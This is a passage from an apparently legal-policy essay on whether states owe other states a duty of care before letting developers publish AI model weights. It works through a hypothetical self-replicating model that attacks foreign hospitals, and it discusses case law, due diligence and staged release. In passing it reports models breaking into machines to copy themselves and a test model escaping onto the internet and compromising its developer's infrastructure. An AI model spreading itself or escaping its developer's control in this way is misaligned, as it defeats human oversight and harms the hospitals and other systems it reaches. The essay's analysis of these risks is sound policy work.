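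Governments can also restrict the supply of chips, which is unusually concentrated. Nvidia, AMD and Intel lead the market in AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture (Goldstein, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, 2026). Chip controls can slow the training of new models and make the largest existing ones hard to run at scale. But they don't affect chips already sold, and small models need very little hardware. By November 2026, according to his blog, the software developer Simon Willison was running a 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on a laptop (Willison, 2026). The most successful open-weight model in Palisade's experiment was the same size.

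The remaining option is to make computers harder to break into. Closing a vulnerability protects a machine from any attacker who would have used it, whatever model they have and wherever they got it. AI can help, and Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to its partners for that purpose. For the same reason, Özcan and colleagues want operators of critical infrastructure to meet stronger security standards. But patching is slow, and a worm like the one in the Toronto experiment can use the same security advisories as the defenders.

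People other than the developer, often outside the releasing state, control most of these measures. If State A learned in the seventh month that a replicator was spreading, it could order hosting sites on its territory to remove the model, ask State B to find the person responsible, and share technical details with State C, but it could not stop the copies. The hospitals in State C would have to protect themselves against a model they had no part in releasing, and some would not have the money or staff to do it. How much that should count against State A depends on how strictly the law treats irreversible risks.

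### Stolen weights

A defender of open release might reply that private weights are not safe either, because a spy or a criminal could steal them, an employee could leak them, or a model could copy itself out. OpenAI's record gives this some support. The model that reached the internet during a test in July 2026 also compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure. A rival can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities without its weights, by training another model on its answers, and OpenAI searches for users who attempt this. The defender could then argue that if dangerous models will get out anyway, a state gives up little by allowing developers to publish them.

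Keeping weights private does not guarantee permanent control, since they can be stolen. But better security makes theft less likely, while publication is certain to give strangers the weights. Publication also usually reaches more people than theft does. An intelligence agency that steals a valuable model has good reason to keep it to itself, and it probably has other ways of attacking foreign computers. Publication gives the model to people who could never have broken into a leading developer's servers.

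If the thief posts the weights online, most of these differences disappear, and the developer can't recall the weights, just as it couldn't if it had published them itself. But the state might then be at fault for failing to require adequate security, rather than for permitting the developer to publish. The risk of theft seems to be a better argument for securing weights properly than for releasing them.

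### Staged release

A developer can put off deciding whether to publish a model by releasing it in stages, first to a small group and then more widely as the developer learns how the model behaves. As long as the weights stay private, the developer can stop at any stage or go back to an earlier one.

Several hosted models have been released in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, which had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in supposedly secure networks. In June, selected partners got Mythos 5 while the public got the restricted version. After the directive, the government again allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 before it lifted the controls. It also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI also moves a model from isolated research to staff use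 and then to the public, with a safety review before each step.

A developer that intends to publish its weights could first offer the model as a hosted service for some months. It would learn what people try to do with the model and could correct some faults while a correction would still reach every user. Defenders could use the time to find and fix the weaknesses that the model is good at exploiting.

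Hosted use would not reveal everything, because customers cannot change the weights, and they see the model with its safeguards in place. The developer would also need to test the model as a hostile downstream actor might use it. OpenAI did something like this before publishing gpt-oss by fine-tuning the model to carry out malicious tasks. It concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. For a model that can replicate itself, the equivalent would be to remove the refusals, build the best harness the developer could, and see how far the model spread on an isolated network. State A's regulator would have learned a good deal more from such a test than from the 30% figure.

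Staged release delays the benefits of open weights for researchers and small companies, and a developer that waits may see a competitor publish first. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests, which no common standard required.

Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers might one day give the weights of some advanced models only to verified users for approved purposes. This would let outside researchers study a model in ways a hosted service does not allow, but each recipient would hold a complete copy. Meta tried a version of this in 2023, offering the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about two weeks, someone had posted them publicly online. A developer that wants to be able to reverse its decision to release a model therefore has to learn most of what it needs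 to know about the model before sharing the weights with anyone.

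## Does international law require states to prevent this kind of harm?

No treaty deals with the publication of AI weights. The Council of Europe adopted the first binding treaty on AI in May 2024, but according to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), it does not specifically address the danger that AI could wipe out humanity. If State A owed State C any duty of care when it let the developer publish the weights, that duty must come from customary law or human-rights treaties.

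A customary rule exists when states generally follow a practice and accept that the law requires it. Lawyers call that acceptance *opinio juris*. Much of the argument about computers and the duty of prevention is about whether there is enough such acceptance.

### A smelter and a minefield

The best-known source of the duty is the Trail Smelter arbitration. Sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted over the border and damaged crops and forests in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed by treaty in 1935 to put the dispute to arbitrators, who issued their final award in 1941. The tribunal held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct and set up a system to control the fumes. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a note from the United Nations' disarmament research institute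 (UNIDIR), summarizes the rule as follows: a state may neither do significant harm to another country from its own territory nor let anyone else do so.

The award supports State C's case because a company had caused the pollution and Canada had only permitted it. But the smelter had been polluting for years and both governments knew it, so the tribunal did not have to decide what a state must know before the duty applies. The wind also carried the fumes to the fields without any further human act, whereas somebody in State B had to download the model, modify it and launch the replicator.

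Knowledge was the central issue in the Corfu Channel case. In October 1946 British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines. It refused to infer that Albania knew about them merely because they were in its waters. But Albania had been watching the strait so closely that the Court concluded it must have known. In 1949 the Court held Albania responsible because Albania had not warned the ships. One of the Court's reasons was that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

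Kenny (2023), of the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, reads the Corfu Channel case narrowly. Kenny argues that Albania had to warn the ships because they had a right of innocent passage through the strait, and that the case does not create a free-standing duty of care for every kind of activity. The judgment partly supports this reading, because the Court relied on the freedom of shipping. But the Court also listed, separately and in general terms, a state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights, which supports a broader reading.

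Even on the broad reading, the Corfu Channel principle fits published weights poorly. The attacker worked from State B. The only relevant event in State A was the publication, which does not in itself violate any right of State C. State A also knew much less than Albania, which knew about particular mines in a channel that ships were using. If State A's regulator had asked, it would have learned only that the model could copy itself in a laboratory.

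Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, apply the principle to AI more broadly. They think a state need not have known of the harm if it should have known. They would often find that it should have, because AI is well known to fail in situations it wasn't trained for. In their example, a state lets companies on its territory use facial recognition on ethnic groups abroad that the system was never trained to recognise. But those companies run the system themselves from the state's territory, whereas a developer that publishes weights leaves others to run the model.

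The principle would fit better if State A learned of a continuing use of its territory. Suppose State C reported, during the attack, that a website in State A was hosting the weights together with a ready-made harness for spreading them. State A would then know of something specific it could stop, and it would have to act. But a takedown would not help the hospitals much by then.

### The 2001 articles on prevention

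The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* set out the duty in more detail. They are separate from the Commission's articles on state responsibility, adopted the same year. They are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only "took note" of them (Pemmaraju 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), so they bind states only where they reflect customary law.

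Article 3 requires the "state of origin" to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm across borders, or at least to minimise the risk. Under Article 2, the state of origin is the one where people plan or carry out the activity. If the activity is publication, State A is the state of origin, even though it has no border with State C.

These articles suit State C's claim better than the Corfu Channel principle because they apply to lawful activities and depend on risk rather than on knowledge of a wrongful act. The test of risk is objective and depends on what a properly informed observer would have seen at the time. The Commission's commentary adds that a state must continually look for activities that carry such a risk, so State A could not defend itself by saying that its regulator never asked about it.

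States have occasionally accepted fault of this kind. After a chemical spill from the Sandoz company polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not taken due care in regulating its pharmaceutical industry.

Article 2 also defines the risks that count. The Commission considers the probability of an accident and the size of the damage together, and the combination has to be significant. A high probability of significant harm qualifies, as does a low probability of disastrous harm, but a very low probability of merely significant harm does not. For instance, a one-in-a-thousand chance that a release would shut down hospitals across several countries might well qualify, while the same chance of a day's disruption at one company would not. Although the Commission gives no formula, and nobody can yet reliably estimate the chance that a particular release leads to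 a replicator, State C would not have to show that disaster was likely.

State C also could not rely on hindsight. Under the commentary, an activity is not risky merely because harm eventually results from it. A court would have to look at what people knew on the day the weights were published. Before December 2024, an informed observer had little published evidence that open-weight models could copy themselves. By the summer of 2026, that observer could read about models that broke into other machines before copying themselves.

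The duty continues after an activity begins. In the commentary's example, an earthquake makes a safe reservoir dangerous, and continuing to run it becomes a risky activity. A better harness could likewise make a published model dangerous. A state cannot recall weights as it could drain a reservoir, so discoveries made after release mainly affect what it should do about the next model and about sites that still offer the old one.

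### Are disabled hospitals a "physical consequence"?

The biggest obstacle for State C is Article 1, which covers only activities that risk causing harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission added this phrase to exclude harm caused by monetary, socio-economic and similar policies. Under its commentary, the activity must itself have a physical quality, and the harm must follow from that quality by a law of nature, not from an "intervening policy decision". A weapons stockpile falls within the articles because explosives can go off by accident, but not because somebody may choose to use the weapons in a war.

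State C would first argue that the damage is physical. Article 2 defines harm as harm to persons, property or the environment, and the commentary mentions effects on human health and industry. Patients who die because a hospital's systems have failed are physically harmed, and a power cut is a physical event that has little in common with a change in interest rates. State C could add that a replicator runs on physical machines and uses electricity. It could also argue that only governments make "policy decisions", so a criminal's decision to launch the replicator does not break the link.

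State A would reply that Article 1 concerns how the harm is caused as well as what the harm is. A file of weights does damage only when someone runs it for that purpose. It does not explode, leak or burn. If the articles do not cover the deliberate use of stockpiled weapons, they should not cover the deliberate launch of a replicator either.

The comparison with weapons is imperfect because a replicator, once launched, spreads to new machines without any further human decision. In that respect, its spread is more like a fire in a weapons stockpile than a series of shots. The case for applying the articles would be considerably stronger if a model accidentally copied itself out of a user's computer without being told to, because the damage would then come from the model's own tendencies. But in the case of States A, B and C, a person modified the model and launched it, so State A has the better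 reading of Article 1, even though the damage in the hospitals clearly counts as harm.

State C's claim could still survive, because customary law may be wider than the articles. The Commission included the physical limit to keep its subject manageable, not because it found that the duty stops there. Coco and Dias argue that the duty, which they call the no-harm principle, predates environmental law and grew out of disputes about weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda. They quote the Commission's first rapporteur on the subject, Robert Quentin-Baxter, who wrote in 1983 that nobody had meant to confine it to ecological questions.

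That quotation gives State C only limited support. Quentin-Baxter was defending a scope that covered all "physical uses of territory", so his remark supports extending the duty beyond the environment but not beyond physical activities. Coco and Dias also cite practice on non-physical harm, including anxiety about nuclear damage and the cost of moving people away from danger. In both examples the loss is intangible or financial, but the hazard behind it is physical. State C's case differs because its damage is physical and the doubt is whether the duty covers harm caused by software.

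### The dispute over cyberspace

States have argued for more than a decade about whether they owe each other due diligence over cyberattacks. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. The group listed this as a voluntary norm, and did so again in a 2021 report that all five permanent members of the Security Council joined. States in a parallel UN process, open to every state, could not agree on any wording about due diligence for its own 2021 report.

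The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by legal experts under the auspices of NATO's cyber defence centre, went further. Rule 6 treats due diligence as a binding general principle. It forbids a state to let others use its territory, or cyber infrastructure under its governmental control, for operations that affect the rights of other states and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires a state to take feasible measures to end such operations, but the experts did not read it as a general duty to take preventive measures.

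Kenny accuses the *Manual* of presenting a proposal as existing law. The *Manual*'s director, Michael Schmitt, acknowledged in 2015 that states were resisting such a duty, and Kenny finds no real change in their positions before the *Manual* appeared. States also have a practical reason to resist, because the duty would restrain their own operations as well as those of others.

Kenny's account of state opinion dates from December 2023, and opinion has since moved. In November 2024 the European Union and its 27 member states declared due diligence a binding obligation of conduct. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, which reports research from the centre in Tallinn, finds that by early 2026 most NATO allies regarded the duty as binding, with Britain and the United States the exceptions. An older entry in the centre's legal toolkit, CCDCOE's *Due diligence*,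 also lists Canada and Israel among the states that describe it as a voluntary norm. The main positions differ on what a state must know as well as on whether the duty binds:

| Who | Binding? | What the state must know | What it must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN expert group, 2021 | Listed as a voluntary norm | It is aware of the act or has received notice in good faith | Take reasonable steps to detect, investigate and address it |
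| European Union and its members, 2024 | Yes | It knows or ought to know | Take feasible measures against the operation, with no duty to monitor everything |
| New Zealand, 2025 | "Not yet convinced" | Actual knowledge, if the duty exists | Take reasonable steps to end the activity |
| Britain and the United States | Not yet | No duty, so no agreed test | No legal requirement |

The EU's position is set out in the Council of the European Union's *Declaration on a Common Understanding of International Law in Cyberspace* (2024). New Zealand's *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (2025) is the clearest recent expression of doubt. It also weakens Kenny's claim that the UN reports clearly show that states do not consider themselves bound. New Zealand is itself sceptical, but it describes it as "not settled" whether the voluntary norm also reflects a legal obligation.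 The 2021 report also observes that norms exist alongside existing law, so listing something as a norm does not prove that no law covers it.

Over 100 states have published positions on how international law applies in cyberspace, alone or through bodies such as the African Union, according to the European Union's *EU Statement* (2026). Not every published position accepts a duty of prevention, and the United States and China, home to many of the leading open-weight developers, have not accepted one. The United States denies that the duty is binding, and China joined the consensus that listed it as a voluntary norm. France, where Mistral is based, accepted the duty through the EU declaration. The International Law Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025, and its rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, acknowledged in her first report in April 2026 that the legal character of due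 diligence is unclear.

This debate has limited bearing on State C's claim against State A, because every version in the table concerns how a state should respond to attacks that use its territory or its computers. The EU's phrase "ought to have known" allows a claim against a state that chose not to look, but it still refers to knowledge of an attack. None of the versions clearly requires a state to stop a company from publishing a tool that someone may later use elsewhere. They apply much more naturally to State B, if it knew or should have known that someone on its territory was launching a replicator. They would also apply to any state that found the replicator running on its computers and did nothing.

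### Duties to protect life

Human-rights treaties require states to protect people's lives as well as to refrain from killing them. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, this includes taking reasonable measures against foreseeable threats from private individuals and companies. A state that ignored strong evidence that a model could disable hospitals might therefore breach this duty to its own residents.

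A state owes human-rights duties to people within its jurisdiction, which usually means people on its territory or under its control. The patients who died in the case of States A, B and C were in State C, and State A had no control over them. In a 2026 position paper, Slovenia accepts that these duties can apply abroad where a state exercises power or effective control, and adds "functional jurisdiction where appropriate". New Zealand considers the law unsettled on when a state exercises jurisdiction over people abroad by cyber means.

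The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, takes a wider view. In its 2018 comment on the right to life, it called on states to regulate activities on their territory, including those of companies, that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the lives of people abroad. This standard fits State A's situation better than effective control does, but the Committee's comments do not bind states. The attack also came seven months after publication, and a stranger had to modify the model first, so the impact was hardly direct.

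Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life, combined with the precautionary principle, gives states a duty to regulate AI. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing action against serious or irreversible harm. They regard precaution as a general principle of international law and conclude that states must act to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even if the probability is low or unknown. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact legal content.

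Their argument covers foreign victims more easily than State C's can, because it concerns extinction, which would kill a state's own residents along with everyone else. A duty to those residents would be enough to require the state to act. An attack on hospitals in State C alone would give State A's residents no claim to such action. A replicator might spread back to State A, and a careful government would regulate with that in mind, which would incidentally protect State C. But State C would still have no claim of its own for the damage to its hospitals.

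### How general is the duty?

Coco and Dias rely mainly on the Corfu Channel and no-harm principles. They consider international obligations technology-neutral, so a duty that covers a factory also covers an AI system, and they argue that states must take care over AI's design and development as well as its use. They say the risk alone can trigger the no-harm duty, because a careful state keeps up with scientific developments. They wrote the chapter in 2021, and their examples involve companies or governments using AI, for instance to intercept private data or test robots. Applying their argument to models published for others to use extends it beyond those examples.

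They also hold that a state breaches the no-harm principle only once harm has occurred and it has failed to pay compensation. This is hard to reconcile with a duty to take care. On this view, State A could avoid a breach by paying for the damage, however careless it had been, but would be in breach if it declined to pay after taking every reasonable precaution.

Kenny argues, more fundamentally, that due diligence is a standard of effort that belongs to particular rules and cannot create an obligation where states have made no rule. In the 2010 Pulp Mills case, about a factory on a river between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice described prevention as a customary rule, but in the context of environmental damage. In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the Court said it was not setting out general law for every duty to prevent. The rules of environmental law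 took years to develop, and Kenny sees no authority for applying them wholesale to cyberspace.

When states have not said whether an existing general duty covers a new technology, Coco and Dias presume that it does unless states exclude it, while Kenny thinks states have to extend it. In an earlier article, *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, Coco and Dias tried to avoid an all-or-nothing choice by pointing to a patchwork of overlapping duties in different areas of law. Kenny thinks this amounts to much the same claim.

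Kenny's argument is strong for cyberattacks, because states negotiated over due diligence in that area and chose voluntary language. It is weaker for serious cross-border injury in general. The Trail Smelter tribunal had no earlier international decision on air pollution to follow, so it drew on decisions in disputes between American states. If states had needed a separate agreement to create a duty for each new kind of harm, Canada would have had a good defence.

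A general duty may also have no obvious limit. Security researchers publish descriptions of software flaws and tools for breaking into computers, and criminals use both. If a state had to answer for every useful thing that someone later misused abroad, it would have to police a great deal of ordinary publishing. The threshold in Article 2 helps limit the duty, since most such tools have no real chance of causing a disaster. A powerful hacking tool that cannot copy itself would be harder to exclude, and a court might hesitate to recognise a duty whose limits it could not define.

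### State C's best claim

State C's strongest basis for a claim against State A is the customary duty to prevent significant harm across borders, and the 2001 articles are a guide to what that duty requires. This duty is the only basis that directly addresses what State A allowed to happen on its territory before publication, and it does not require State A to have known about an attack. The Corfu Channel principle is better suited to a claim against State B.

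To win against State A on this basis, State C would have to persuade a court to apply the duty outside the environmental field and to accept software as the source of the harm. No court has yet done either. The deaths in hospitals make the first step easier, because the duty has always covered injury to people and property as well as to nature. The second step is harder, and State C would do best to stress that the replicator spread by itself and to argue that the physical limit in Article 1 limited the Commission's project, not the duty itself. Even if the court took both steps, State C would still have to show that State A took too little care and should be held responsible for what a stranger did seven months later.

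The identity of State A might matter too. If State A were an EU member, State C could cite the 2024 declaration to show that State A already accepts a binding duty of care outside environmental law, although that duty does not yet cover publication. If State A were the United States, it could reply that it has never accepted such a duty for cyberspace, and that a state is not bound by a customary rule if it persistently objected while the rule was forming. State C would then need to argue that the attack on its hospitals was an ordinary cross-border injury that happened to be carried out by computer.

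## How much care must a state take before it lets weights be published?

Even if a court accepts that the duty of prevention covers publishing weights, State C must still prove that State A took less than reasonable care.

Governments have argued about what counts as reasonable care since at least the American Civil War. A private shipyard near Liverpool built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy, and Britain, which was neutral, failed to stop it leaving port. The ship went on to capture or destroy dozens of American merchant ships. In the arbitration that followed, Britain argued that a government owed other states the care it ordinarily took in its own affairs. The United States wanted care in proportion to what was at stake. According to the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), the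 tribunal seems to have preferred the American definition. The tribunal also criticised Britain for overlooking a neutral state's obligation to amend its laws when they are too weak.

The *Alabama* case was decided under rules of wartime neutrality that the two governments had agreed beforehand, so it does not settle what a state's duties are regarding software. But its facts are quite close to State A's. A private company built the ship, other people armed it abroad, and Britain lost its best chance of stopping it once it sailed.

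### What sets the standard

The modern rule is close to the American definition. The International Law Commission expects more care as the hazard grows, and much more for activities that rarely go wrong but are disastrous when they do. Courts apply the test objectively, so State A could not satisfy it just by insisting that it had been careful. McIntyre warns in *The Current State of Development of the No Significant Harm Principle* that the standard can be uncertain in practice. In State A's case, some factors raise the standard and others lower it.

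A state is not responsible for consequences that nobody could have foreseen. But the state only has to have been able to foresee the kind of harm and roughly how bad it might be. The Commission asks whether the state knew, or should have known, that the activity carried a risk of significant harm. State C would not have to show that State A could have predicted the person in State B or the choice of hospitals as a target.

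In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice held that care must rise with both the probability and the seriousness of the possible harm. State A's 30% figure, from trials against an easy target, measures neither. The chance of an attack on hospitals was presumably much lower, though nobody can put a number on it. The seriousness is easier to judge, since the WannaCry worm had already disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017.

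A state must investigate the risk despite this uncertainty. The Court held that states must actively seek the scientific information needed to assess a risk, and that new knowledge can raise the standard of care. A government with a leading AI developer on its territory would therefore have to follow research on replication, including work done abroad, without waiting for the developer to raise it.

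The care required also depends on a state's resources. The Court accepts that a state's failure to prevent harm may not be a lack of diligence if the state cannot afford to obtain scientific information or act on it. Few states with a leading developer could use that excuse. The hardware for a basic test is cheap to rent. Skilled evaluators are harder to find, but a small country could ask another country's testing institute for help. It could also make the developer pay for testing, since the Commission expects the operator of an activity to bear the costs of prevention.

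Technical standards normally specify how much care is required, and the Court takes account of non-binding ones. Self-replication has no agreed scale of measurement and no agreed limit. State A could argue that it had no benchmark to enforce, but it also could not defend itself by showing that its developer had met one. That defence helped Uruguay in the Pulp Mills case.

### The pulp mills on the River Uruguay

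Uruguay approved two pulp mills on its side of a river it shares with Argentina. A 1975 treaty required it to inform Argentina and negotiate first, but it authorised construction before the talks ended. The International Court of Justice (2010) held that this breached the duty to negotiate, because talks would be pointless if one side could go ahead in the meantime. The court also counted work on the foundations as construction.

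Argentina lost its claim about the pollution itself. The Court found "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had failed to act with due diligence over the mill then in operation (quoted in Cariboni, 2010, *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River*). Argentina had not shown that the mill's discharges exceeded the water quality standards set by the two countries' river commission, but no such commission has set a limit for State A's developer.

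For State C, the most useful part of the judgment is the International Court of Justice's holding that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment when a planned industrial activity may do significant harm across a border. A state that skips the assessment has not exercised due diligence. Each state decides what its assessments contain, but they must be completed before the project goes ahead. In its 2025 opinion, the Court confirmed that the underlying principle also applies to planned activities outside industry, although it was still considering environmental risks.

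If a court applied the same rule to weights, State C could establish a breach by showing that the release carried a risk of significant harm and that State A never assessed that risk. It would not need to prove that a careful state would have blocked the release. State C might not gain much from such a finding, though. In Pulp Mills, the Court treated its declaration of the procedural breach as a sufficient remedy and awarded Argentina no compensation.

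### Authorisation, assessment and balance

The Commission's 2001 articles set out a procedure for meeting the general standard. The dispute over "physical consequences" affects every article, but they remain the most detailed account of what a careful state does.

Under Article 6, a covered activity needs the state's authorisation before it starts, and so does any major change to it. Publishing a purpose-built harness for an existing model might be such a change, since the Toronto experiment relied so heavily on its harness. If the operator breaks the terms, the state must respond, ending the authorisation if necessary. Unlike with a factory, ending the authorisation is almost useless once a model has been published.

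Requiring authorisation for every upload would be unreasonable, because people post thousands of modified models on Hugging Face and hardly any of these models could do serious harm abroad. The International Law Commission expects states to identify risky activities by recognisable features, such as the substances a factory uses, rather than assess every activity on their territory. For models, the equivalent might be skill at coding and at breaking into computers. A full review would then make sense for any model that reaches level 3, meaning that it can break into a weakly protected machine and install a copy of itself.

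Under Article 7, the state must base its decision on an assessment of the harm the activity could do in other countries. The developer may carry out the assessment, but the Commission presumes that the state will appoint an authority to evaluate it and will accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. State A's developer had done part of the work, but its 30% figure doesn't connect the risk with the harm that might follow, as an assessment must. A reviewer would need results from a more hostile test and would also have to judge whether outsiders could match those results within a year or so.

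If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, Article 8 requires the state to notify the countries likely to suffer it, and to wait up to six months for their response before deciding. Notification works best when only a few neighbours are at risk. A replicator could reach any country with vulnerable computers, so State A would probably have to notify them through an international organisation, as the Commission suggests for information that concerns many states. Notice would help, because State C could use the time to patch its hospitals' computers. But six months is a long wait for a developer whose competitors are also publishing.

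Article 10 lists what states should weigh when they consult each other about such a project. State A could argue that open weights let researchers study the model and small companies adapt it, both at home and in State C. State C could point to the scale of the possible harm and the difficulty of repairing it. Another factor is whether the developer could achieve the same thing by other means, such as offering a hosted service, releasing the model in stages or publishing a weaker one. State C's own standards also count. If it lets its developers publish similar models untested, it has little basis for objecting when State A does the same.

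The International Law Commission accepts that preventive measures should not cost so much that they make an activity unviable. A few weeks of testing would be unlikely to ruin a developer, but a permanent ban might if publishing weights is its whole business. Delegates in the UN General Assembly's legal committee raised the question of whether this balancing diluted the duty of care. The Commission's special rapporteur thought it helped to define the duty and did not weaken it. On that view, State A could cite the benefits of open release as a reason to approve a model, but not as a reason to skip the assessment.

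### "Stringent" care and fossil fuel licences

International courts have recently demanded more of states over climate change. In advisory opinions, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (May 2024) and the International Court of Justice (July 2025) both called the standard of care stringent. Such opinions do not bind states, but they carry great weight. As Columbia Law School's *Doing the utmost* (2025) explains, the Tribunal held that an obligation of due diligence can be "highly demanding" and does not depend largely on a state's discretion.

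The International Court of Justice held states to a stringent standard of care on climate change because scientists have established the risk beyond dispute, every state contributes to it and is affected by it, and it is urgent. A self-replicating model could also threaten every state, but the science is much younger and less settled. A court that wanted to apply a stringent standard to the publication of weights would need another reason, and the best candidate is that publication cannot be undone.

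The Court's remarks on licences come closer to State A's case. It held that a state's failure to take appropriate action on emissions, for example by granting licences to explore for fossil fuels, may be a wrongful act. Like State A, the licensing state answers for its own failure to regulate, not for what the companies do. Licensing oil exploration also resembles permitting a model's release in that a private company supplies something, other people use it, and harm follows in other countries, perhaps much later. The Court also expects the assessment of individual projects to cover possible downstream effects.

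The comparison is weakest on how people use the product. Foster reports in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law* that two of the judges, Bhandari and Cleveland, observed that companies produce fossil fuels for people to burn. Everyone who uses the fuel as intended adds to the harm. Almost everyone who downloads a model uses it harmlessly, and the attack on State C happened only because one person misused the model. A government that licenses an oil field can be fairly sure that emissions will follow if the company strikes oil, but a government that lets a developer publish weights is less able to predict harm because it depends on how strangers use the model.

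Nobody can yet measure how much one release adds to the risk of a replicator, and no treaty sets a target. In climate cases, judges can draw on scientists' measurements of each state's share of global emissions and compare the state's efforts with what the climate treaties require.

In one respect, though, State A had less room for error than a state that licenses oil exploration. State A's developer only had to upload a file, whereas an oil company still has to find oil and usually needs further permits to extract it, which gives the government more chances to stop the project.

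### Why the care has to come first

Much of the law on prevention assumes that a government can reverse its decision to permit an activity. The International Court of Justice allowed Uruguay to build at its own risk once the negotiation period was over, although Argentina still objected. It had found earlier in the case that construction would not create a fait accompli, so a later judgment could still protect Argentina. The Court also required continuous monitoring after a project starts, and the Commission's articles provide for suspending an activity while states consult.

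Most of these measures do little once the weights are public, so nearly all the care that could have kept the model from the attacker had to come before the upload.

The Court has linked care with irreversibility before. In Pulp Mills it repeated a passage from its 1997 judgment on a dam project on the Danube, which called for vigilance because environmental damage is often irreversible and compensation cannot fully repair it. A release can be irreversible without all of its harm being irreversible. Defenders might remove a replicator and restore the hospitals' computers, and a model that is dangerous in 2026 may be fairly harmless in 2030 if computers are better protected by then. But the patients' deaths could not be undone, and anyone who wanted to try again would still have the weights.

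Irreversibility matters when there is also a real risk of serious harm and a chance of learning more by waiting. It can't justify government review on its own, or states would have to approve every scientific paper, since publishing a paper can't be undone either. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the value of waiting in a 1974 article about building on natural land.

Their reasoning also applies to weights. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model brings a benefit of $20 million in each of two periods. It has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it also does $50 million of harm in the first period and $450 million in the second. Tests during the first period will show whether it is dangerous.

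| Choice | First period | Second period | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now, irrevocably | 20 − 5 = 15 | 20 − 45 = −25 | −10 |
| Wait for the tests, then publish if safe | 0 | 90% of 20 = 18 | +18 |
| Release now in a form the developer can withdraw, and withdraw if dangerous | 20 − 5 = 15 | 90% of 20 = 18 | +33 |

The power to withdraw the model is worth 43, the difference between −10 and +33. Having that power avoids expected harm of 45 in the second period and gives up expected benefits of only 2.

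At a 10% risk, a government would reject irrevocable release anyway, because the expected total is negative. Arrow and Fisher's point is clearer at 5%, where publishing at once yields +15 but waiting yields +19, so a release that is worth making can still be worth delaying. Waiting is the better choice unless the chance of danger falls below about 4%.

A hosted service is the obvious way to release a model and keep the power to withdraw it. Its benefit would probably be less than 20, because users cannot modify the model. But hosting the model during the tests and then publishing it if it is safe would still be better than waiting, as long as the benefit of the hosted period is more than 5, the expected harm in that period.

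The result depends heavily on the quality of the tests. Suppose they miss half of all dangerous models, and a dangerous model published one period late still does the full 500 of harm. Waiting and then publishing would yield −6, so never publishing would be better.

The answer also depends on whose losses the government counts. If nine-tenths of the harm fell on other countries and all the benefit stayed in State A, publishing at once would be worth +35 to State A and waiting would be worth only +18. A government that considered only its own residents would therefore publish at once, but the duty of prevention requires it to count other countries' losses too.

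### The precautionary principle and its critics

Unlike the government in the example, real governments don't know the odds, so the precautionary principle becomes relevant. Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration applies it to cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. In its 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice treated precaution as part of due diligence. It agreed with the law of the sea tribunal that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". The replication experiments of 2026 surely count as such indications.

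The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has gone further on climate measures. According to Columbia Law School, the court says states should avoid technologies whose effects nobody has fully verified. Applied to AI, that standard would rule out nearly every release, since nobody has fully verified the effects of any large model.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including regulation, because every option carries some risk. Restricting open weights also has risks. Researchers would lose models they need to build defences, as Nicolas Papernot fears, and the few companies with powerful hosted models would face less competition. But Sunstein accepts a narrower form of precaution for catastrophic harm.

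International courts apply a fairly modest version of the precautionary principle. Measures have to be cost-effective, and vague fears are not enough. In the Danube case, Hungary tried to end its treaty with Slovakia because of newly discovered ecological risks. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument and, as the International Law Commission notes, thought Hungary had other ways of dealing with a vague peril. In Pulp Mills, Argentina argued that precaution obliged Uruguay to prove the mill safe. The Court refused to reverse the burden of proof, but it expected a respondent state to help produce evidence in its possession. State C would therefore have to prove its case, but State A should not withhold any test results it held.

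This modest version supports requiring tests before publication much more strongly than it supports a ban. Tests are a small burden compared with the possible harm, and they reduce the uncertainty that makes the decision hard. To justify a ban, a government would need more evidence, such as results showing that the model spreads well through a realistic network.

### What each state should have known

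The date of a release matters a great deal, because the evidence changed so quickly. No court has drawn these lines, but a reasonable government might have acted roughly as follows:

| Date of publication | What an informed government could know | Reasonable care |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 2024 | Little evidence that any open-weight model could copy itself | Follow the research |
| December 2024 to April 2026 | Some models could copy themselves to machines they already had access to | Ask developers for their own replication tests |
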